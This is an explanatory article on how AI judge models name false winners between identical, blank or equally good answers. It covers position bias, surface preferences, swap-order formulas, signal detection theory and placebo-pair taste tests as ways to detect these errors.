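# Do AI judges pick winners when there is nothing to choose between? False preferences and the checks that detect them

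## What an AI judge does, and what counts as an uninformative comparison

An AI judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that compares or scores the answers of other models. Developers use AI judges because many chatbot requests have no answer key. A program can check a sum but not whether a travel blog post is engaging, and paying people to read thousands of posts is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as often as the readers agreed with each other.

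People now use the verdicts of such judges to rank competing models and train new ones. Both uses depend on the winning answer being better than the other. But a judge may name a winner even when the two answers are identical, both blank, equally good, or equally bad.

### From prompt to verdict

A program builds the judge's prompt by pasting the user's question and one or more answers into a template of instructions, which often includes a rubric (the qualities to weigh). The judge model writes a reply, usually with some reasoning first, and a parser extracts the verdict.

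*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for the common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one answer and scores it, in this case with an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers, A and B, and names the better one. Prompts used in practice can be more elaborate. The one in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a model's answer in slot A and a high-quality reference answer in slot B, and tells the judge to avoid position bias, a tendency to favor one slot whatever it contains. Whether a judge can follow that instruction has to be tested.

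*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge configuration by six components: the model checkpoint, the chat template, the rubric, the decoding settings, the parser and the serving software. Changing any of them makes a different judge. This matters for ties because the parser can change the result. If the model writes that both answers are fine, one parser may record a tie, another may discard the comparison as invalid, and a badly written one may default to answer A, recording a winner that the model never named.

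### Scores, pairs and ties

Zheng and colleagues pointed out drawbacks of both formats. With pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (45 pairs for ten models, 4,950 for a hundred). Separate scores can miss subtle differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

The format also strongly affects how often a judge declares a tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, ran the same GPT-5 judge on the same 7,000 pairs in both formats. When the judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, largely because it used only about twenty distinct values. When it saw both answers together and could reply A, B or TIE, it chose TIE on 3.9%. Many of the tied scores hid real differences. On 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels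 favored one answer, the judge picked a winner 97.9% of the time with the pairwise prompt and was right on 78.5%.

So pairwise judging recovers information that coarse scores lose. It is less clear what a judge that rarely declares ties does when there is no difference to find. In Landesberg's main benchmark, the reference labels tied on 16.1% of pairs, about four times the pairwise judge's rate. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a judge given the option to declare a tie may not use it.

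Many prompts don't allow a tie. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, ask the judge which answer it is more confident is correct, "1 or 2?", and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) restricts the judge's output to a field that accepts only 0 or 1. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the verdicts could include a tie or "unclear", but trains a judge with only two. When a judge must choose between two copies of the same text, no single pick is a mistake. A fault can show up only over many pairs, if the picks favor one slot or one style of writing when they should split evenly. If the prompt allows a tie, picking a winner in such a comparison is always an error. The term "false preference" refers only to this error.

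Differences in how often judges call ties also affect comparisons between them. Two judges may pick the same winner in every clear case and still disagree often, because one calls ties freely and the other rarely does. *LLMAdBench* (2026) ran eight judges on a task with the options A, B and tie. It reports each judge's tie rate because large differences in tie use change the measured agreement, even after a correction for chance.

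### From verdicts to rankings and rewards

The simplest summary of many pairwise verdicts is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats that of a fixed reference model. Ties commonly count as half a win. Suppose a model and the reference give equally good answers to 60 questions out of 100, and the model wins 20 of the other 40 and loses 20. A judge that calls the 60 ties gives the correct win rate of 50%. A judge that is biased toward the model's layout and picks it in 45 of the 60 gives a win rate of 65%, which makes the model look clearly better than the reference even though they are equally good.

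To rank many models at once, evaluators usually fit a Bradley-Terry model. Each model i gets a strength θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

p(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a one-unit advantage gives the stronger side about 73%. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The plain formula has no term for why an answer won, so a win on layout counts as much as a win on substance.

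Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes model rankings, currently uses this procedure, according to its working document *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. To rank models on 220 professional tasks, it draws one judge per comparison from a panel of three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5), counts ties as half-wins and fits a Bradley-Terry model. Its legal benchmark instead uses pointwise judging, in which judges mark each work product pass or fail on every rubric item.

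Developers also cite evidence from AI judges when they release a model. Anthropic's release documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an automated behavioral audit found the model slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of how the company audited its Mythos Preview model, describes 2,300 sessions in which one model probes the model under test and a separate judge model scores its behavior on roughly thirty dimensions.

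In training, a verdict stops being a measurement and becomes an instruction. The team behind the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) had a judge score several candidate answers to each prompt from 1 to 10. They took the highest as "chosen" and the lowest as "rejected", and trained the model to favor the chosen one. Reinforcement learning uses the score more directly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) the model writes eight answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the reward is

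r = (score − 1) / 4,

so that a score of 1 earns nothing and a score of 5 earns the full reward of 1. The training method then makes answers that beat the average of their group more likely. If two of the eight are equally good and the judge puts them one point apart, a quarter of the whole reward range separates them for no reason. Pairwise verdicts can serve as rewards too, and both *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) use them for tasks whose answers no program can check.

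### Five comparisons with nothing to choose

A comparison is uninformative when the answers contain no difference that affects their quality. This can happen in five common ways. The examples below all answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Kind | Example | Correct verdict | What a tester must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | "Canberra." in both slots | Tie, or the same score twice | That the two strings match |
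| Blank text | An empty string in both slots | Tie, or no credit for either | That the strings are empty |
| Fixed or off-topic text | A pancake recipe against a weather report | Tie, or no credit for either | That neither text addresses the question |
| Different answers of equal quality | "Canberra." against "It's Canberra." | Tie, or equal scores | That neither is better under the rubric |
| Two useless answers | "Sydney." against "Melbourne.", or two refusals | Tie, or no credit for either | That both fail, and fail equally |

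Two identical answers are the clearest case of an uninformative comparison, because a tester can tell that neither is better without assessing the question or the answers. Two blank answers are also identical, but Usami and colleagues treat them separately from ordinary duplicates. A blank answer tests how the software handles unusual input, and some systems reject it before it reaches the judge. A tester who combines the two kinds of pair may mistake an input-handling problem for a general fault in the judge.

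Evaluators also often compare fixed text with a real model's answers. The fixed text comes from a "null model", which returns the same canned response to every question. The canned response should lose, because only the real model's answer addresses the question. Like the pancake recipe, the null model deserves no credit, so any win rate much above zero is spurious.

Before using two different answers as an equal-quality pair, testers have to establish that they are equal, which is hard partly because equality depends on the rubric. "Canberra." and "It's Canberra." are equal if the rubric asks for correctness, but perhaps not if it rewards brevity. Usami and colleagues dropped 51 pairs in which the source benchmark had marked both answers as good, because nobody had independently checked that the two meant the same. For short programs, they could certify equivalence by checking every input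 in a declared finite set. If nobody has checked that the answers are equal, a judge that picks one may have found a real difference that the tester missed.

Two useless answers can also differ in ways that indicate which model is better, as Remeli and Hardt show. They converted five benchmarks with known answers into free-form questions and had judges compare the models' responses. In almost 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide between them. A ranking built from those pairs alone still followed the models' true accuracy fairly well. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, fell only from 0.80 to 0.68. Part of the explanation was what they call echo, where a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself, which weaker models do more. When the researchers added repeated text to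 answer A, the probability that OpenAI's o3 chose A fell from 0.65 to 0.29.

Preferring the answer that stops could be seen as relying on a superficial cue, or as fair, since most readers would prefer it too. Two answers can both be correct without being equally good, or both be wrong without being equally useless. A verdict on such a pair should count as a false preference only if the rubric specifies that the remaining difference doesn't matter.

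### Why agreement with people is not enough

The idea of testing a judge on identical answers dates back to the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues that introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge". In section 3.3, they studied verbosity bias, the tendency to favor longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and pasted the rephrased version in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. "As a calibration", they added that the judges always returned a tie for two identical answers. They gave no number of pairs for this check, and the models are now more than three years old. Passing it was also a poor guide to how a judge would handle the padded lists, since two of the three judges failed on those almost every time. Later researchers developed this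 check into a test with declared inputs and counts.

Most readers took from the paper that GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% between one human and another. The 85% figure leaves out every vote in which either side called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. When those votes are included and inconsistent verdicts are counted as ties, agreement drops to 66% (63% between humans). Chance agreement also drops, from 50% to 33%, so 85% and 66% are not directly comparable. Still, the excluded votes made up roughly a third of the total, and they are the most relevant to how a judge handles two answers with nothing to choose between them.

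Ordinary test sets tend to include few or no pairs without a real difference, because people build them from pairs with a known better answer. Suppose a test set has 950 pairs with a real difference and 50 with none, and two judges are each right on 90% of the 950. One judge calls all 50 of the others ties and scores 90.5% overall. The other picks a winner every time and scores 85.5%, which is still respectable. If the tester drops the 50 pairs because they have no "correct" answer, both judges score 90%. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint in *Judge Reliability Harness* that agreement with human raters on small validation sets gives "limited assurance" about how a judge will respond to changes in formatting, wording or length.

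Accuracy also falls as the answers get closer in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time when the two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. Landesberg's pairwise judge was right on 94.1% of pairs with a large quality gap and 66.3% of those with a small one. A judge's average accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many easy pairs the test set contains.

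Rankings can be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are false preferences. In Remeli and Hardt's experiments, the judge's ranking of the models had a rank correlation above 0.9 with their ranking by accuracy, even though in most comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong. Errors that favor no particular model tend to cancel over thousands of verdicts, and the pairs with one right and one wrong answer move the ranking toward the order by accuracy. But the experiments covered only questions with known answers and did not test models tuned to win comparisons.

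The judge's task is harder in training, because the answers it compares usually come from a single model. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) imitated both situations, using one set of answers from six models of clearly different ability and another set entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges were inconsistent roughly 200% more often on the single-model set.

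## Theory: how a judge names a winner when there is no difference

A judge can name a winner between two equal answers, such as "Canberra." and "It's Canberra.", for three reasons. The judge model samples its words from a probability distribution, so it may pick one answer on one run and the other on the next (random variation). It may pick whichever answer comes first (position bias). Or it may pick "It's Canberra." in either order because it favors full sentences (stable surface preference). Evaluators have two easy remedies, asking again and swapping the order, but neither removes all three effects.

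| Source of the verdict | Repeating the same prompt | Swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | Averages out | Barely helps, since one swap adds only one more run |
| Position bias | Stays | Cancels |
| Stable surface preference | Stays | Stays |

### What repeating can and can't remove

Repeating the comparison helps only if the evaluator looks at how the verdicts split. If the judge is in effect choosing at random, 101 runs will split about evenly, which suggests that there is nothing to choose between A and B. A majority vote over those runs still produces a winner, because an odd number of A-or-B votes cannot tie.

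Many evaluators instead set the temperature to 0, so that the model always writes its most probable next word. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. But a judge can be consistent at temperature 0 even when its preference is very slight. A model that gives "A" a probability of 51% and "B" 49% names A every time at temperature 0, though it splits its verdicts about evenly when it samples.

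Repeating a comparison does not remove position bias, no matter how many times it is done. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks slot A agrees with itself perfectly, and they found two widely used judges that were highly repeatable but strongly biased by slot. Zhu (2026) similarly argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt measures only the noise in the model's sampling. A tester has to vary the wording of the instructions to learn whether the verdicts depend on it.

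Adding more judges has the same weakness if they share a bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models a jury whose members' errors are correlated. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three independent judges is right 78.4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right 71.4% of the time, which is hardly better than a single judge.

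### Separating the answer from the slot

Swapping the order lets an evaluator calculate how much of a score belongs to the answer and how much to the slot. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, set this out for a judge whose verdicts run from +2 (the first slot is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let q be the judge's preference for a particular answer and b its preference for the first slot. With that answer in the first slot, both push the score the same way. With the answer in the second slot, q changes sign and b doesn't:

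forward = q + b

reversed = −q + b

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2q, and adding them leaves 2b, so

q = (forward − reversed) / 2

b = (forward + reversed) / 2.

Suppose the forward score is +0.9 and the reversed score is +0.7. Then q = (0.9 − 0.7)/2 = 0.1 and b = (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. An evaluator would report a clear win for the answer after running only the forward order, or for its rival after running only the reversed order, even though nearly all of either win comes from the slot.

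Even the remaining 0.1 may be noise. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate of q from a single swap has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 50 runs in each order.

The method also assumes that the two preferences add, which fails near the ends of the scale. With q = 1.5 and b = 1, the forward score should be 2.5, but the scale stops at 2, so the formulas return q = 1.25 and b = 0.75. Gondara and colleagues therefore checked their estimates with identical pairs. For these pairs q must be zero, so any verdict other than a tie shows the slot bias directly.

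Averaging the two orders removes b from the result, but evaluators should look at the orders separately first. A q of 0.1 could come from a judge with no slot bias or from one with a bias of 0.8, and only the second needs fixing. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) go further in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, which covers experiments where people compare two stimuli. They call data pooled across orders uninterpretable when order affects the responses.

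Swapping the answers cannot show why q is above zero, because q is positive whether the judge prefers an answer for its quality or for its appearance. A tester can therefore use the formula to identify a stable surface preference only when they already know that the answers are equally good.

### Splitting the false preference rate

Many judges return only A, B or tie. For these, Usami and colleagues divide the false preference rate into parts. They judge each pair of equal answers in both orders, which can turn out in four ways:

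- The judge calls a tie both times, which is correct.
- It picks the same answer both times, which suggests a stable surface preference.
- It picks the same slot both times, which suggests position bias.
- It names a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other.

A pair with two winners contributes two false preferences and a pair decided in one order contributes one. Since there are two verdicts per pair, dividing by the total number of verdicts gives

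false preference rate = (share of pairs with the same answer twice) + (share with the same slot twice) + ½ (share decided in one order only).

Suppose a judge compares 20 equal pairs, each in both orders, and so gives 40 verdicts. In 4 pairs it picks the same answer both times, in 6 it picks the same slot both times, in 4 it picks a winner in only one order, and in the other 6 it declares a tie both times. That makes 8 + 12 + 4 = 24 false preferences, or 60% of the verdicts. The formula gives the same result: 0.20 + 0.30 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.60.

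Another judge could reach 60% by picking the same slot in both orders for 12 pairs and calling ties on the rest. A third could reach it by picking the same answer in both orders for 12 pairs. Swapping the order would cancel all of the second judge's false preferences but none of the third's. Usami and colleagues found that judges with similar overall rates differed in this way.

Swapping the answers once can't separate stable preferences from luck, though. A judge that picks a winner at random every time will choose the same answer twice in about half the pairs and the same slot twice in the rest. The formula would then give a stable surface preference of 50%, even though the judge has none. Repeating the comparison in each order reveals the error, because only a real preference will recur consistently.

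When a judge's verdicts differ between the two orders, evaluators can count the pair as a tie. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead assigns the win at random. The same paper gives its judge a "no preference" option because forced choices between equal answers add noise. Random assignment favors neither side, but it puts some of that noise back.

### From false preferences to a ranking

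False preferences change a win rate only to the extent that they favor one model. Suppose a share e of the comparisons are between equal answers, the judge names a winner in a share f of those, and a share s of those wins go to the model under test. If the model wins half of the remaining comparisons and ties count as half a win, then

win rate = ½ + e × f × (s − ½).

When s is one half, the false preferences cancel, however many there are.

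The effect of position bias depends on how often each system's answer is shown first. If a judge picks the first answer in all 100 comparisons between blank answers, a system that is always shown first wins 100 times, while a system shown first in half of them wins 50 times.

| Order of the answers | Result | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model X always first | 100 wins to 0 | A perfect score for X |
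| Order drawn at random | About 50 to 50, with a standard deviation of 5 wins | Usually a near-draw, but a gap of 60 to 40 or wider about once in 18 tests |
| Every pair judged in both orders | Exactly 100 wins each out of 200 | A draw |

With the order fixed, a Bradley-Terry fit has no finite answer, because moving the two models' scores further apart always makes the recorded verdicts more probable. Fixed orders occur in practice. Gondara and colleagues scheduled a tournament by listing order and found that slot bias had produced winners. Swapping the order gives the correct win rate, but all 200 verdicts behind it are false preferences, so the false preference rate is worth reporting as well.

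A stable surface preference is harder to deal with. Suppose two models give equally good answers to 805 questions, and the judge, which never calls a tie, picks the model with the neater layout 55% of the time. That is about 443 wins to 362. If the judge had no lean, the standard error of the win rate would be √(0.25/805), or about 1.76 percentage points, so the observed excess of 5 points gives

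z = 0.05 / 0.0176 ≈ 2.8.

A result this far from 50% would occur by chance less than once in 200 tests, and most evaluators would call it significant. On the Elo scale, which chess and many model rankings use, the gap is

400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 35 points.

The test correctly detects that the judge favors one model, but it doesn't show whether that preference has anything to do with quality, and here it doesn't. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't change the preference, because each answer keeps its layout.

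Collecting more data makes this error look more certain. If the judge has a steady 55% lean, the estimate converges on 55% instead of the correct 50%, and z is one tenth of the square root of the number of pairs. It would be 1.4 for 200 pairs, which most evaluators would dismiss, and 10 for 10,000. Calling ties reduces the error. If the judge called 80% of the pairs ties and kept its 55% lean on the rest, the win rate would be 51% and the gap about 7 Elo points.

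*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes the same problem using a judge's error rates. A raw win rate estimates how often the judge prefers a model, which can differ from how often people do. Suppose people prefer each of two models half the time, and the judge agrees with 90% of their votes for model X but only 80% of their votes for its rival. X's win rate is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. This judge agrees with people 85% of the time and still reproduces the 35-point gap.

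In principle, evaluators can correct for this by measuring the two agreement rates on a sample with human labels. The correction for this example is

corrected win rate = (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.50.

But suppose the evaluator borrows the rates from a comparison of other models, where the judge agreed with people 85% of the time on both sides. The formula then gives 0.40/0.70, or 57%, which is worse than no correction. A weaker judge makes the denominator smaller and these errors larger. In a case study on exam questions, Fiedler found that shared rates produced a confident estimate that the better of two models was the worse one. Fiedler also warns that close comparisons stay fragile even when the rates look stable, because a modest leftover bias is enough to make one model appear better.

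### Sensitivity and criterion

The obvious remedy for false preferences is to tell the judge to call more ties. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint lights and sounds, explains what this can achieve. It describes an observer who receives noisy evidence and reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how much the evidence differs with and without a signal, and the criterion is where the observer sets the threshold.

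Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. H is the hit rate, here the share of really different pairs on which the judge names the better answer. FA is the false alarm rate, here the false preference rate. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Sensitivity d′ and criterion c are then

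d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)).

A positive c means that the judge is reluctant to name a winner. Three invented judges show how the two numbers come apart:

| Judge | Finds the better answer when there is one | Names a winner when there is none | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient prompt | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Same model, strict prompt | 50% | 16% | 1 | +0.5 |
| Better judge | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

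The strict prompt cuts false preferences from 50% to 16%, the same rate as the better judge. But d′ stays at 1, and the judge now misses half the real differences. A tester who looked only at equal pairs couldn't tell the strict prompt from a real improvement.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's model adds a second threshold. The observer picks the first item if the perceived difference falls below the lower threshold, picks the second if it falls above the upper one, and is undecided in between. If the thresholds aren't symmetrical around zero, the observer shows position bias even when the items are equal. With thresholds at −2 and +1, as in one of their illustrations, an observer shown two equal stimuli picks the first about 8% of the time and the second about 24%.

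Two language models can have similar sensitivity but different criteria. When Dong and colleagues tested models on deciding whether to use a tool, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy on one benchmark (0.65 and 0.64), though one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. The researchers then used training to shift the criterion in four models without a significant change in sensitivity. Deciding whether to use a tool is a different task from judging answers, so these results show only that criterion and sensitivity can change separately in a language model.

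In an experiment closer to judging, Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt. Its false preference rate on pairs built to be equal fell from 25.8% to zero. On pairs where one answer met one more requirement than the other, its success rate fell from 94% to 50%, and the misses became ties. A raised criterion would produce this pattern, but the experiment can't rule out that sensitivity also fell, because a false alarm rate of exactly zero gives no finite d′ and the researchers had few strict-prompt results. They add that failing to find a change in sensitivity doesn't show that it stayed the same, which also applies to Dong and colleagues' result.

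*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested prompts ranging from a plain request for a preference to strict instructions to ignore citations and call ties. In its most useful pairs, both answers reached the same correct final answer, but one gave the full reasoning while the other displayed citations and omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two human annotators agreed that the fuller answer was better in 91 of 100 pairs. Under the second-strictest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the fuller answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest, GPT-5.5 picked it 2.0% of the time, a drop of 98 percentage points from the plain prompt. The judges were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was clearly wrong, so a test on easy pairs would not have revealed the loss.

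The judges may partly be following instructions, since a judge told to put correctness first has grounds for calling a tie between two correct answers. Zhao and colleagues treat the strictest prompt as a stress test. They also recovered the lost distinctions by using two calls to the model. The first reduces each answer to a record of its content, without the citation display, and the second compares the records. The three commercial judges then picked the fuller answer 97% to 100% of the time, at more than five times the cost. The judges could evidently still detect the difference, although the first call does part of the judging by noting any missing support.

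Zhao and colleagues conclude that a tie is correct when the answers are equal, reasonable when people can't agree on a winner either, and a loss of information when people see a clear difference. A judge's overall tie rate combines all three cases.

### The argument over forced choice

Some evaluators instead forbid ties, because an observer who feels undecided may still have useful information. Peirce and Jastrow's *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885) describes experiments in which they slightly changed the pressure on a subject's fingertip, either up and then down or down and then up. The subject had to say which order it was and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where zero meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". Across the three sets of trials they report, the zero-confidence answers were still right 62% to 70% of the time, and a tie option would have discarded that information.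 If the errors are independent, a majority vote over a hundred answers, each with a 62% chance of being right, will be right about 99% of the time.

Landesberg's comparison of scoring formats, described in the previous section, is a modern counterpart. With each tie counted as a coin toss, the judge agreed with the reference labels 60.5% of the time when it scored answers separately and 80.6% when it compared them directly. The direct comparison wasn't strictly forced choice, because it allowed ties, but the judge rarely declared one.

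Peirce and Jastrow's result depends on conditions that an AI judge may not meet. The pressure always changed, so every question had a right answer and no subject faced the equivalent of two identical texts. Peirce and Jastrow also used shuffled cards to set the order of the changes, so a habit of guessing "up first" couldn't be mistaken for skill. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* states the second condition formally: forced choice removes the effect of the criterion only if the observer is equally likely to pick either interval when there is no signal. A judge with position bias does not meet this condition.

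García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that forced guesses contaminate the data because an undecided observer may guess "first" too often. The results then mix perception with habit, and a binary record can't separate the two. In their simulations, adding an "undecided" response gave more accurate estimates. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI judges, which can name unstable winners when differences in score are weak or nonexistent.

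Forced choice also hides why an observer is undecided. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference, where nothing favors either option, from conflict, where strong reasons favor each. They illustrate indifference with a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with one that will kill either your mother or a thousand other people. Bradley-Terry and similar models treat both kinds of indecision as noise between two decisive answers. In Flanigan and Si's simulations of people's preferences, allowing reports of indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn what someone wanted. A judge could likewise face conflict when comparing an accurate but confusing answer with a clear one that contains a small error, and indifference when comparing two copies of the same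 text.

Whether forced choice is safe also depends on how the verdict is used. A program that must show a user one of two answers loses nothing by picking either when they are equal, and it gains when a faint preference turns out to be right. But a ranking combines thousands of such picks, so a 55% lean toward one model's layout becomes a 35-point Elo lead.

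## Controlled tests with identical, blank and equivalent answers

The most direct way to measure false preferences is to give a judge pairs in which neither option is better, allow a tie, and count how often it names a winner. Food scientists ran this test on people more than twenty years ago, and most subjects named a winner.

### People who prefer one of two identical samples

In a taste test with a "placebo pair", a consumer tries two samples of the same product and says whether they prefer the first, the second, or neither. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave such pairs to more than 2,000 people. When the product was potato chips and people wrote their answers on a sheet, about 70% reported a preference and only about 30% chose "no preference". Listing the "no preference" option first, second or third made no significant difference.

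Offering more ways to say "no preference" raised the share of people who chose one, to as much as 60% with two or three such options. Ticking boxes at random would produce similar figures, since one option in three gives 33%, two in four give 50% and three in five give 60%. Random ticking can't be the whole explanation, because Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans did. Still, the false preference rate clearly depends on the answer form as well as on the taster. The same may be true of AI judges. A prompt that offers "both good" and "both bad" as separate verdicts might draw more ties than one with a single tie option.

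In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) repeated the test with potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, and a majority again reported false preferences. They treat the placebo result as a measure of the test's "hidden demand characteristics", the cues from which people infer what kind of answer the experimenter wants. Someone who is given two samples and asked which is better may well assume that one of them is.

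Kim and colleagues also had people rate each sample on a scale, and inferred a preference from the two ratings. This produced slightly fewer false preferences than asking for a preference directly. A six-point scale produced the fewest, which the researchers attributed to its smaller number of categories. For a similar reason, Landesberg's GPT-5 judge often gave tied scores when it scored answers separately. A coarse scale creates ties whether or not the samples differ, so a drop in false preferences doesn't by itself mean the measurement has improved.

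A smaller and more recent study, *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2015), looked at whether individual tasters were consistent. Consumers took three kinds of test that mixed identical samples with slightly different ones, such as fruit drinks with 7% and 8% sugar. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any of the tests. The sweeter drink and the saltier chips came out ahead in all three, though the lead was statistically significant in only two cases. Yet people who answered consistently within one test often changed their preference in another. In a poster on the work, Lam and colleagues recommend relying on combined results when products differ only slightly.

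These researchers call their samples "putatively identical" because two chips from the same bag are never exactly alike. Some tasters may have detected a real difference, such as a little more salt. An AI judge can be given two exact copies of a text, so a preference between them cannot reflect a real difference. However, this may also make the test easier, since the judge can detect that the texts match.

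### Comparing with the placebo rate instead of 50/50

A placebo pair also gives researchers a better baseline for real products. Suppose 100 people compare two drinks, and 45 prefer the first, 45 prefer the second and 10 have no preference. A test of whether the preferences depart from 50/50 finds nothing. But suppose that in the same test with two identical drinks the counts would be 35, 35 and 30. Jeon and colleagues show how to use such counts as the expected frequencies in a chi-squared test, which measures how far the observed counts are from the expected ones:

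χ² = (45 − 35)²/35 + (45 − 35)²/35 + (10 − 30)²/30 ≈ 19.0.

A value this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The drinks probably differ, and consumers fall into two equal groups. If the counts for the real drinks were instead 35, 35 and 30, a company could report that 70% of consumers had a preference, but two identical drinks would have produced the same percentage.

This calculation treats the placebo rate as exactly known. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) show in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that such a test gives too many false positives unless the placebo rate comes from a very large sample, because the placebo counts also vary by chance. If the two samples are the same size and the products are identical, the statistic is on average twice as large as the test assumes. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time then gives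 them about 22% of the time. With ten times as many people in the placebo sample, the rate falls to about 7%. Comparing the two sets of counts directly avoids the problem. If 100 people had also tasted the placebo pair in the example, the direct comparison would give a χ² of 12.5. That is weaker evidence than 19.0, but a value this large would still arise by chance only about once in 500 tests.

Researchers can also use the placebo pair to screen people. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, consider keeping only people who report no preference between identical samples, reasoning that they are less likely to invent one between different samples. However, screening often leaves only 20% to 35% of the original sample, according to Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014) in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*.

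Both teams reduced the loss by changing the questions. Sung and colleagues had more success with some answer options about buying a product than with options about liking it. Xia and colleagues used unusual instructions and questions to reverse the pressure to report a preference, and kept 80% to 90% of their sample. But instructions that make "no preference" the easy answer may also lead people with a slight preference to choose it. A test with a placebo pair can't detect this problem, because people have no real preference between the two items.

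An evaluator using an AI judge faces the same problem with the judge's prompt, but can repeat the same comparison many times and in both orders. This is harder for food scientists, because their tasters get full and can remember their last answer.

### Identical text and blank text

Usami and colleagues expanded Zheng and colleagues' brief check on identical answers into a measured test. They call the rate of false preferences on pairs with nothing to judge "dark current", after the small current that a light detector produces in darkness. The first version of their study, from June 2026, tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The prompt told the judge that the two answers might be equally good and allowed a tie.

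Each judge gave 120 verdicts on a mixture of identical sentences, empty strings and strings of spaces. The two Qwen models called a tie every time. Llama named a winner 80 times, a "dark current" of 67%. That figure pools all three kinds of input, so it may not be Llama's rate for identical sentences alone.

That conclusion would be wrong, as the later, expanded version of the study makes clear by reporting the three kinds of input separately:

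| Input in both slots | Verdicts by Llama-3.1-8B that named a winner |
|---|---|
| Identical text | 0 of 40 |
| Empty text | 40 of 40 |
| Whitespace only | 40 of 40 |

Llama called a tie on every identical pair but on none of the blank ones, so its dark current was 67% because two thirds of the pairs were blank. With 100 identical pairs and 20 blank ones, the same judge would have had a dark current of 17%.

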